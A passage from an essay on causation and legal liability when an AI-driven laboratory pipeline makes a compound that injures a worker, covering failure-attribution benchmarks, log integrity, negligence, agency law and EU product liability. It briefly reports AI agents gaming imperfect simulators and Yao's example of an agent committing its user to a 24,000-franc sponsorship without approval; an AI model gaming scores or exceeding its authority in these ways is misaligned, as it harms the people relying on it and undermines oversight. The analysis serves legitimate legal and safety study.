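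Halpern's remedy is to start by writing down a causal model, which lists the variables and gives equations for how each depends on the others. People who disagree about the cause can then argue about which model is better. For 212, though, part of the model is missing. Halpern mentions a patient who dies after taking a new drug. NESS can't establish whether the drug was to blame unless we already know what the drug does. The same is true of a newly invented compound like 212. Even a perfect record of the pipeline could show only that the technician breathed in 212, and toxicologists would still have to work out whether it causes asthma.

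### Degrees of responsibility

Both tests give only a yes-or-no answer. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead assign each factor a *degree of responsibility*. The degree is 0 if the factor is not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter has degree 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six supporters has degree 1.

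Take the version of the pipeline in which L adds its own hazard screen. For the robots to make 212, M's model had to propose it, S's simulator had to miss the hazard and L's screen had to miss it as well. Let *m*, *s* and *l* each be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

harm = *m* × *s* × *l*.

All three factors equal 1, and setting any one of them to 0 prevents the harm with no other change. So k = 0, and each factor has degree 1/(0 + 1) = 1.

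Suppose instead that three AI agents review each compound, two approvals are enough, and all three approve 212. If the first agent alone had refused, the other two would still have passed it. The first agent's vote becomes decisive only if one of the others also switches to refusing. So k = 1, and each agent has degree 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. By the same reasoning, the low score and the override in the earlier example each have degree 1/2, while M's proposal still has degree 1.

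These numbers don't measure fault, and they don't add up to 1 as shares of the blame would. They total 3 for the two missed checks and the proposal, and 1½ for the three reviewers. M's model gets the maximum for proposing a compound that two other companies had undertaken to check, which may have been reasonable. If the third reviewer had correctly refused, the other two would each have had degree 1. Its mistake halves their numbers, but it shouldn't reduce their fault, since they did exactly the same thing in both cases.

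Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, and define a separate *degree of blame* to account for what someone knew. This is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely each seemed. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

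The run of 100,000 candidates in the previous section had a 63% chance of producing at least one hazardous compound. If it produces one, the decision to run the pipeline is a but-for cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Otherwise the degree is 0. An investigator who knew the miss rates therefore has a degree of blame of 0.63, compared with 0.01 for a run of 1,000. An investigator who believed that the simulator never missed anything has a degree of blame of 0, which seems far too generous. Halpern answers that one can instead use the beliefs the person should have had, and that lawyers will argue about what those are. That argument is about fault, which the formula doesn't determine.

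### Finding the faulty step in a log

All of this depends on knowing what happened. A long run can produce a log too long for a person to read closely, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the fault.

The baseline study, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together to answer real-world questions. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the *decisive error*, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition applies the but-for test and, if several mistakes pass it, selects the earliest. Each expert spent 23 to 31 hours labelling and was unsure of 15 to 30% of the labels.

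A language model, usually GPT-4o, then tried to reproduce the labels. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when given the whole log at once. It was best at finding the exact step when it went through the log one entry at a time, but even then it was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the step.

The rule for breaking ties can decide which company looks responsible, even when the facts are the same. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns the failure to a later step if that step was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. In the pipeline with L's extra screen, this rule points to L, while the earliest-mistake rule points to M, if proposing a toxic compound counts as a mistake.

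Newer models do much better on the 2025 test. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs. The percentages imply that there were only 28 long logs, so each one changes a score by almost four percentage points. *ASCon* (2026), a model trained for this task, reaches 81.6% for the agent and 63.9% for the step, but on a different set of failures.

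Results are worse on harder material. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,140 long failed runs. The best existing method found the step that caused the failure in 13.2% of them, and a new method that first narrows the log to a few candidate records found it in 24.1%. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and bioinformatics. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in 26.8% of the programming runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A much smaller model that they trained on labelled runs beat all six.

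Some high scores also reflect how researchers built the test. One popular benchmark creates failures by inserting a single error into a run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, no written reasoning followed the inserted error, so choosing the last step with written reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

None of these tests involved a physical laboratory. A model that identifies the right agent four times out of five could help U decide where to look first, but I wouldn't want a court to make S pay on that basis.

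### Rerunning the pipeline

Reading logs has a limit that better models won't remove. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They instead want an experiment that restores the system to an earlier state, changes only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and lets the system continue.

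In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ran experiments of this kind on 62 failures by AI agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. A second model read each failed run and replaced one action, and the original agent then continued from that point five times. Because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any change, Canale and Soulis subtracted the success rate after replaying the original action. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. For five failures, no model found a repair that worked. A model's agreement with the others about which step was faulty was also a weak guide to whether it could fix the failure. GPT-6 Astra agreed with most other models more often than any other model did, but came eighth at repairs.

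Changing one action at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test. In the override example, neither correcting the toxicity score nor cancelling the override would have stopped 212 on its own, but doing both would have. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore looks for the smallest sets of changes that undo a failure.

Reruns can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools failed at random, then restored them from identical files. When the tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original. When they failed 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 differed. The files omitted the system's position in its random number sequence, and once the researchers recorded that too, every run matched the original. Comparing the restored copies with each other would not have exposed the problem,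 because they all matched.

In Case A, nobody can rerun the technician's exposure, but M and S could rerun everything up to the order for L's robots if they had kept the old versions of their software. If M's model runs on somebody else's servers, an exact rerun may be impossible, and the best anyone can do is repeat the step many times and see how often 212 comes up.

### What the log must hold

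Chen and colleagues measured how much a complete record helps in locating a fault. They gave a model full logs of 220 failures, including everything each component received, its configuration and its tool calls. The model found the step that caused the failure 30.3% of the time. This fell to 17% without the inputs and configuration, and rose to 33.3% when the model could rerun the system. They also estimate that in at least 21% of the failures in the 2025 test, developers could not reliably find the fault from the agents' outputs alone.

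A laboratory needs further records, because much of what matters happens outside the software.

| Record | What it would help to settle in Case A |
|---|---|
| Model version, every prompt (including system prompts), random-number state | Whether M can repeat the proposal, and whose instructions led to it |
| Earlier proposals, and the scores and rankings the model received | Whether the model had drifted towards compounds that S's simulator misjudges |
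| Simulator version, settings, score and warnings | Whether S knew of a weakness, and whether the warning got lost on the way to the investigator |
| Cutoff and approvals, with names and times | Who let 212 through, and what they could see |
| Instrument readings and calibration, with both the commanded and the actual conditions | What the robots made, how much of it, and whether the ventilation was on |
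| Overrides, alarms and manual work, with names and times | When the dispenser jammed, who opened the enclosure and what protection they had |

The earlier scores are easy to overlook. Tomašev and colleagues regard simulations as useful filters but often crude approximations, and they warn that AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well without achieving the real aim. M's model learns only from compounds that have passed S's simulator. Over many rounds, it may increasingly propose a family of compounds that passes because the simulator scores it wrongly. S's error rate on ordinary compounds would then understate the danger, and describing the miss as S's failure alone would be misleading.

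Logs also need to include overrides, because a log of approvals alone would not have included the Toronto researcher's change to the injection limit. M, S, L and U each keep their own files, so they need a shared identifier for each sample and synchronized clocks.

### What a signature proves

After an injury, every company in the chain has a motive to tidy up its records. Digital signatures make this harder. An instrument that signs its data holds a secret key. It takes each reading, together with the time and the sample number, computes a short fingerprint of them (a *hash*), and uses the key to sign it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that key and that nobody has altered the record since. If each record also contains the fingerprint of the previous one, deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain. (In Case B, the six invented readings would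 have no valid signatures.)

A reading with a valid signature can be false if someone puts the wrong vial in the rack or a sensor has drifted. If S signed the toxicity score for 212, the score would still be wrong. L could also sign false data if its staff can get at the key, so the key should sit in hardware that is hard to tamper with.

Missing records are a bigger problem. L could drop the last few entries in the chain without breaking it, unless an outsider holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the enclosure door has no sensor, there may be no record of when the technician opened it. Some legal rules make it easier for injured people to prove their case when someone else holds the evidence, but those rules can't recreate missing evidence.

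The model's own explanation needs the most caution. A signature could prove that M's model produced the reasoning it gave for 212, but not that this reasoning describes the computation behind the choice. Zheng and colleagues found a related gap in small language models. They trained simple classifiers to find the faulty step in a log, using a model's internal activity as it read the log. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier was right on 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right on 14.3% at best. They conclude that the model has more information about the fault than its answers show. The classifier may instead have learned some of the task from its labelled examples, but in either case the model's answers were a poor guide to the information inside it.

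A better way to find out why M's model proposed 212 would be to rerun the same version with one thing changed, such as the cost limit or the rankings from earlier rounds, and see whether 212 still appears.

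## Negligence and the liability of employers and operators

Under ordinary negligence law, the technician would have to prove that each company sued owed the technician a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind that courts compensate. Asthma clearly qualifies, so the dispute would be about duty, breach and causation.

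As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided a case about an injury from an automated laboratory. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) finds few US decisions that explicitly mention AI agents. The closest comparisons involve vehicles. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a motorcyclist's suit against General Motors over a collision with a self-driving test car, in which the two sides disagreed about what the human safety driver and the system had each done.

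Lawyers therefore have to reason from general rules. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the fullest attempt to do this for England. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology. The taskforce published it in July 2026 and concluded that existing law is generally adequate to deal with harm from AI. Judges will probably take the statement seriously, but they don't have to follow it.

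### The claims against M, S, L and U

The claim against **M** is the weakest. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models are unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The claim would be stronger if M had sold the model specifically for designing coatings. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests holding agents built for a particular field to a higher standard than general-purpose ones, but warns that this could leave specialised work to poorer companies with less safe products.

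Even if M owed a duty, it is hard to say what M did wrong. It proposed several hundred candidates on the understanding that somebody else would check them. The technician would have a better case if M knew that its model drifted towards compounds for which simulators give wrong results, and did not disclose this.

**S** is more exposed. The taskforce considers a tool that helps radiologists read scans. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the tool's developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect and harmful. S's simulator fits this description closely because the investigator can't tell a wrong score from a right one.

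The likelier breach is failing to warn customers that the simulator does badly on compounds like 212. Missing one compound isn't a breach in itself, because no simulator catches everything. But the pipeline passed on only a structure and a score. If S put the warning in its documentation and the integrator's software dropped it, S may have done enough. If S gave no warning, it can still argue that the failure made no difference, because the pipeline would have dropped the warning anyway.

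**L** employs the technician and clearly owes a duty. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes robotic arms that depend on every object being in a fixed place, and warns that failures in such laboratories can cause spills and unintended robot movements that endanger workers. If L knows that its dispensers jam, it knows that somebody will open the enclosure. L could have handed out respirators for untested powders without knowing that 212 was a sensitiser. A respirator would probably have protected the technician, but it would not have helped P's customer.

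However, the technician may be unable to sue L. In most US states, workers' compensation pays for injuries at work regardless of fault, and in exchange employees generally give up the right to sue their employer for negligence. The compensation usually covers medical bills and part of lost wages but not pain and suffering, so the technician has a reason to pursue S and U as well.

English employees can sue, and their employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is *non-delegable*, which means the employer remains liable even if it gave that job to someone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce thinks an employer with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm, even if using the AI wasn't negligent.

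U employs the investigator, who chose the cutoff and arranged no other check. Anyone who orders a new powder from a laboratory can foresee that people there will handle it, so a duty of care to them is at least arguable. It is harder to say whether reasonable care required a confirmatory toxicity test. L could have made a small sample under containment, and a toxicologist could have tested it before the robots made a full batch.

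### What a reasonable person would pay for a test

The US judge Learned Hand suggested a way to answer such questions in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke away from its pier. A precaution is required if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L* (here a sum of money, not the laboratory):

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose the test costs $2,000 and the harm would cost $5 million. If the chance of harm is 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.001 × $5,000,000 = $5,000, so skipping the test is negligent. If the chance is 0.02%, the expected loss is only $1,000, and skipping the test is reasonable. The break-even point is 0.04%, or one chance in 2,500.

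This assumes the test always works. If it detects only 30% of sensitisers, even at a 0.1% chance of harm it prevents just $1,500 of expected loss, and the formula doesn't require running it. If it would have missed 212 in particular, skipping it didn't cause the asthma.

The formula is surprisingly lenient towards large pipelines. In the earlier run of 100,000 candidates, five hazardous compounds got past S's simulator, about 0.005% of those that passed. If each hazardous compound causes $5 million of harm, the expected loss per compound that passed is $250. Testing everything would cost about $200 million to prevent $25 million of harm. By this standard, the investigator can skip the test even though some harm is almost certain.

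The answer changes if S tells the investigator where its simulator is weak. If one in 500 of the compounds from 212's chemical family that pass is hazardous, the expected loss is $10,000 per compound, five times the cost of a test. Telling the investigator costs S almost nothing, so under Hand's formula S has little excuse for not doing it.

The formula weighs the cost to the defendant against the losses of everyone at risk, so U can't ignore the technician because the technician works for somebody else. But U, L and P could all run the same test, and only one of them needs to. Economists would usually put the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For the technician, that is probably L, which could provide a respirator, or S, which could provide a warning. For the customer, it is P, which needs to test only the one formula it sells. However, U can't rely on the others if it has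 no reason to believe they are checking.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. US judges generally ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done, without mentioning the formula. In experiments, laypeople give more weight to the expected harm than the formula does, and less to the cost of preventing it. They also rely heavily on custom, but cloud laboratories are too new to have many customs. Following custom is not a complete defence either. In 1932 Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although few tugs then had them.

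### Foreseeing the unexpected

U will argue that nobody could have foreseen what 212 would do. Courts generally ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, and two British cases from the 1960s, one Scottish and one English, show how much the answer depends on how the harm is described. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, and the explosion burned him. The defendants lost because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion wasn't. In *Doughty v Turner*, workers let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a vat of molten salts. The heat set off a chemical reaction that nobody then knew about, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby, who sued and lost.

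Case A looks more like the lamp case, because chemists have long known that inhaling some powders causes asthma. If 212 had instead hurt people through a reaction new to science, U could rely on the vat case.

Foreseeability is harder to judge here because the investigator wanted a pipeline that might find compounds no chemist would have thought of. The technician's lawyer can argue that anyone who seeks unexpected compounds should expect some to be dangerous. U's lawyer can reply that every accident in research would then be foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing. I think both have a point. Knowing that some new compounds will be dangerous is a good reason to require general precautions, such as containment and a test before sale, but a poor reason to make U pay for a hazard that no available test could have revealed.

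The taskforce similarly considers the developer or deployer of AI that acts autonomously "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that treating AI failures as a foreseeable class can help establish that somebody owed a duty. But doing so doesn't help a court divide the fault between S and U.

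### Employees, contractors and software

An employer has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability* or *respondeat superior*. If the investigator was careless, the technician can claim against U. U may also be liable for its own failure to train or supervise the investigator, which *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) classes separately as negligent supervision.

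Vicarious liability doesn't apply directly to software. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains that under English law, a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system isn't a legal person. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, likewise treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

This can matter a lot to the technician. Suppose U employs a toxicologist who carelessly passes 212. U has to pay even if it chose and trained the toxicologist well. If U replaces the toxicologist with a program that makes the same mistake, the technician has to prove that a person was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the program.

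Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that people generally shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Courts can't ask what an AI system intended, so they would apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people and companies that design and use it.

U's relationship with L is different because L is an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor generally isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness, and the main test is who controls how the work is done. L decides about respirators and ventilation, so U wouldn't normally be liable for L's mistakes there. U would still be liable for its own mistakes, such as not telling L that nobody had physically tested 212.

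California is stricter with contractors' employees. Since *Privette v. Superior Court* in 1993, its courts have presumed that whoever hires a contractor leaves workplace safety to the contractor, so the contractor's injured employees usually can't sue the hirer. An exception applies if the hirer kept control over the work and used it in a way that contributed to the injury. It is unclear whether a file that dictates each step to L's robots would count as that kind of control.

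#### Which analogy for AI agents?

Some scholars want to extend these rules to AI. For example, *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) proposes applying *respondeat superior* to AI. In Case A, U would then probably have to pay for the pipeline's mistakes, just as U would for a careless toxicologist's.

Yao often compares the agent to a contractor instead, and reaches nearly the opposite result. A user who sets a goal and lets the agent choose the method is like a contractor's client, and shouldn't automatically answer for methods the user never approved. Because the software can't pay, the liability moves to whoever built or deployed it without adequate limits. Yao's example is a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao compares it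 to an employee on a "frolic" and would make the developer strictly liable.

Yao would have courts tell the two apart by checking the log for a chain of steps connecting the user's goal to the harmful act. Compound 212 was a means to the investigator's goal, so Case A falls under the contractor rule. Liability would then depend mainly on whether the system asked for confirmation before the robots made an untested compound. If it didn't, M or the integrator might have to pay. If the investigator knowingly turned off the confirmations, U would bear more of the loss.

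So a court's choice of analogy could largely decide whether U or a software company compensates the technician. I find the employer analogy more convincing, because U chose to run the pipeline and the technician can easily identify U. The drawback is that U pays for weaknesses in S's simulator that U can't see.

Critics doubt that either analogy fits:

- *AI Agents are not ready* points out that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Nor does the threat of liability deter the agent itself.
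- *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns that an employer may lack the control over AI that *respondeat superior* requires.
- Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying problems, but doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed.

Desai (2026) prefers to use software engineering to solve the problems that agency law identifies. Engineering can arguably control a program more firmly than the law controls a human agent. In the invented pipeline, this might mean that L's robots reject any order that lacks a test certificate.

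### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on October 13, 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on January 1, 2026. It is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

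The law defines AI broadly enough to cover M's model and probably S's simulator. U uses both, so it can't defend itself by saying that the model chose 212 on its own. But the technician still has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and defendants may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". U can therefore argue that S was mostly to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen a proposal like 212. The second argument comes fairly close to blaming the AI.

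The California Legislature added the exceptions late, in September 2025, to clarify the bill after the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet complained that it might keep out any evidence about an AI system.

The ban may not change the outcome of many cases. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an earlier version of the bill in *AB 316* (2025), it knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. It cited Air Canada's failed attempt to persuade a British Columbia tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the misled passenger $812.02.

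### When the technician can't prove who was careless

Courts have several rules that help people who can't get at the evidence. One is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which allows a court to infer negligence if this kind of accident doesn't normally happen without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury. The rule could help the technician if one of L's robot arms swung into them, but it doesn't help much with S's simulator, because the simulator misses some compounds even when everyone has been careful.

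A bolder version comes from *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a 1944 California case. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't say who had hurt it. The court let him sue the doctors and nurses who had looked after him and required them to explain what had happened. The technician is in a similar position, since M, S, L and U hold all the records. But the defendants in *Ybarra* were caring for one patient in one hospital, and a court might hesitate to apply the rule to companies that have little to do with each other.

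**Alternative liability** comes from the 1948 California case *Summers v. Tice*. Two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he hadn't fired the pellet. The doctrine doesn't fit Case A, because M's proposal, S's score and L's run were all needed to produce the injury. It would fit a case in which two laboratories had each carelessly sent out a contaminated vial and the technician had opened only one.

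**Market-share liability** comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), also in California. Women had developed cancer or precancerous changes because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, and decades later they couldn't identify the manufacturer. The court allowed them to recover from each company a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless the company could show that it hadn't made the drug their mothers took. The rule depends on the products being interchangeable, which toxicity simulators aren't. It might apply if several companies sold 212 as an identical coating and a customer had lost the tin that would identify the seller.

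English law has two further rules. Under the *Fairchild* exception, which courts developed for workers exposed to asbestos by several employers, it can be enough that a defendant materially increased the risk. The second rule, *material contribution*, is described by Mishcon de Reya as covering a single harm to which several parties contributed by breaching their duties, even if no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. Suppose U, L and P each have a vote on 212, two votes are enough, and all three carelessly approve it. No single vote was necessary, because the other two were enough, and none was sufficient alone. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this rule couldn't apply to AI.

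Most of these rules deal with uncertainty about who caused the harm. In Case A, the logs may show exactly what each company did, but the technician would still have to prove that some of it was careless. If the logs are missing, Yao's proposal seems more useful, because it would let a court draw an adverse inference against the company that controlled the logging, or make that company prove its case.

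Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, would go further and presume everyone involved liable unless they can prove they owed no duty of care. They also suggest partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem but not to solve it. That would suit S, which can't change the investigator's cutoff but can report the simulator's weaknesses. Custers and colleagues admit their approach might discourage innovation. L might reasonably refuse small or unusual orders if accepting one meant being presumed liable for any later harm.

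### When one of the companies can't pay

Suppose a court awards P's injured customers $10 million and assigns 50% of the fault to S, 30% to U and 20% to L. (P's own liability depends mainly on the rules for defective products.) S is a small company and has gone bankrupt.

Under *joint and several liability*, the customers can collect the whole $10 million from either U or L, and whoever pays can then claim a contribution from the other. If U and L each pay only their own share, nobody covers S's $5 million. In California, liability for negligence is joint for economic losses such as lost wages, but not for pain and suffering. The last row of the table assumes $6 million of the award is for economic losses. Where liability is joint, the table assumes U and L split S's missing share three to two, in proportion to their own fault.

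| Rule | U pays | L pays | Customers receive | Customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Each pays its own share | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| California's mixed rule | $4.8 million | $3.2 million | $8 million | $2 million |

L can understandably object to the first rule, since it was 20% at fault but pays 40% of the damages, and would pay all of them if U also went bankrupt. But under the second rule, customers who did nothing wrong lose half their compensation because S went bankrupt.

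The choice also affects who joins a pipeline. If each party pays only its own share, U has little reason to care whether S could pay for its mistakes, and a cheap vendor with no assets is attractive. Joint liability gives U a reason to check. But it also encourages claimants to sue U, which is likely to have more money than S, and that may discourage universities from collaborating with small companies.

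### Strict liability for dangerous activities

A few activities are so dangerous that anyone who carries them out must pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Blasting is the standard example. Under the current US *Restatement of Torts*, an activity is *abnormally dangerous* if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

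This rule probably doesn't cover making 212. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a company that had shipped acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a tank car that leaked near Chicago. The court reasoned that care could have prevented the leak, and that the rule depends on the danger of the activity, not of the substance. Respirators and testing could similarly have prevented much of the harm in Case A. The rule would be more likely to cover a pipeline that made explosives or nerve agents.

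The best argument for courts or legislatures to extend the rule to AI is scale. Under Hand's formula, the investigator could run 100,000 compounds without further tests, so U might pay nothing for the five hazardous ones. Courts in negligence cases rarely consider whether someone should have done less of an activity that they carried out carefully. Under strict liability, U would expect to pay up to $25 million, so it would have to decide whether the discoveries were worth that much, and might run fewer candidates.

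Custers and colleagues also argue that those who benefit from a technology should bear some responsibility for its harms. They think this principle may be especially useful for highly autonomous systems, where the people involved may be unable to prevent the harm. Strict liability would also spare the technician having to prove what a careful simulator vendor would have done.

On the other side, *Law Proofing the Future* argues that negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools. "AI" is also too broad a category for strict liability, since it includes spelling checkers and many uses of it are now common. Applying strict liability to AI alone could make laboratories less safe. If U had to pay for every hazardous compound a model picked, but only for carelessness when a chemist picked it, U might go back to using a chemist who missed more hazards. A narrower rule would avoid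 this by applying to anyone who makes very large numbers of untested compounds, whether a person or a program chose them.

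## Strict liability for defective products

P's injured customer has an easier claim than anyone who sues for negligence. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, no matter how careful the manufacturer was. The customer still has to prove that the coating was defective and that the defect caused the asthma.

A new version of this rule is about to take effect in the EU. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the old directive, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The new directive treats software as a product, so M and S may have to pay as manufacturers.

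### When and where the new rules apply

The directive applies to products first sold or put to commercial use after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive continues only for products that reached the market before the 9th, so neither directive would have covered a tin of coating first sold on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date, and the correction appeared in the EU's Official Journal in May 2026.

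An older version of S's simulator may stay under the 1985 rules. But if an update or its continued learning changes it substantially, it counts as newly marketed from that moment.

A directive binds the member states, which must write it into their own laws. At least four had done so by early December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as the first. At that time, Germany and eleven other states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria published a draft that month, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

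A state's delay in putting the directive into national law could hurt the customer, because under general EU law a private person usually can't enforce a directive against a private company until the state has done so. The customer could ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or might have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Products, information and instructions for robots

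Software is a product under the directive whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so M's model and S's simulator are products. L's robots and P's coating are also products.

A *digital manufacturing file* is also a product. It is a digital template with the information that automated machinery needs to make a physical object, such as a design for a 3D printer. The structure of compound 212 probably isn't one, because no robot could make 212 from the structure alone. The detailed instructions that reach L look much more like one. If they made a robot heat a mixture until it exploded, whoever supplied them commercially could be liable as their manufacturer. That supplier is hard to identify in the invented pipeline, because M's model chose the compound, the integrator's software wrote out the steps, and U placed the order. U could also argue that academic research isn't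 a commercial activity.

Information, by contrast, isn't a product. The recitals (introductory explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) exclude the content of e-books and media files, and the mere source code of software. S would probably rely on this exclusion and argue that the simulator ran correctly and only supplied information about 212 that turned out to be wrong.

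S could cite a 2021 decision of the EU's Court of Justice under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

The analogy is weaker than it looks because the newspaper's reader read the advice and decided to follow it, whereas no one considered the score for 212 before the pipeline sent the compound to L's robots. The recitals also state that software can cause damage "through its execution", which describes this case well. S's argument would be stronger if a chemist had read the score, weighed it against other evidence and then ordered the powder. So a more automated pipeline may expose S to more liability, even with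 an identical simulator. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) expects that courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts look at how the manufacturer presented the product and how people could be expected to use it. People often sand down old coatings, so P should have expected the customer to do so.

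Warnings can help a seller's defence, but they don't excuse everything. Some two-part paints contain isocyanates, which are well known to cause asthma, and companies lawfully sell them with warnings. P would have had a better case if it had sold the coating with clear instructions to wear a respirator when sanding, but a long list of every conceivable side effect would not have protected it.

S's simulator is harder to judge. The directive requires courts to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. If S advertised the simulator as a safety filter, the comparison is fair. If S sold it for ranking compounds before laboratory tests, users should have expected less. Even with a safety filter, the public can hardly be entitled to expect better than the best simulator available, which might miss 5% of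 hazardous compounds. The customer would have a stronger case if it showed that the simulator performed much worse on 212's chemical family but gave scores that looked as confident there as everywhere else.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. M could therefore be liable if its model drifted, over many rounds, towards compounds that S's simulator wrongly scores as safe. Such a drift would be a better example of a defect than the proposal of one toxic compound. M could foresee that customers would connect its model to a simulator, and the directive makes the foreseeable effects of other connected products relevant.

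M couldn't avoid liability simply by proving that this tendency developed after it released the model. Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect arose later, but not if it came from software still within their control, and being able to send updates counts as control. M might reply that its model hadn't changed and that the tendency came entirely from the scores U fed back to it. A court would then have to decide whether the model's reaction to those scores was part of the product's design.

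### The customer's claim

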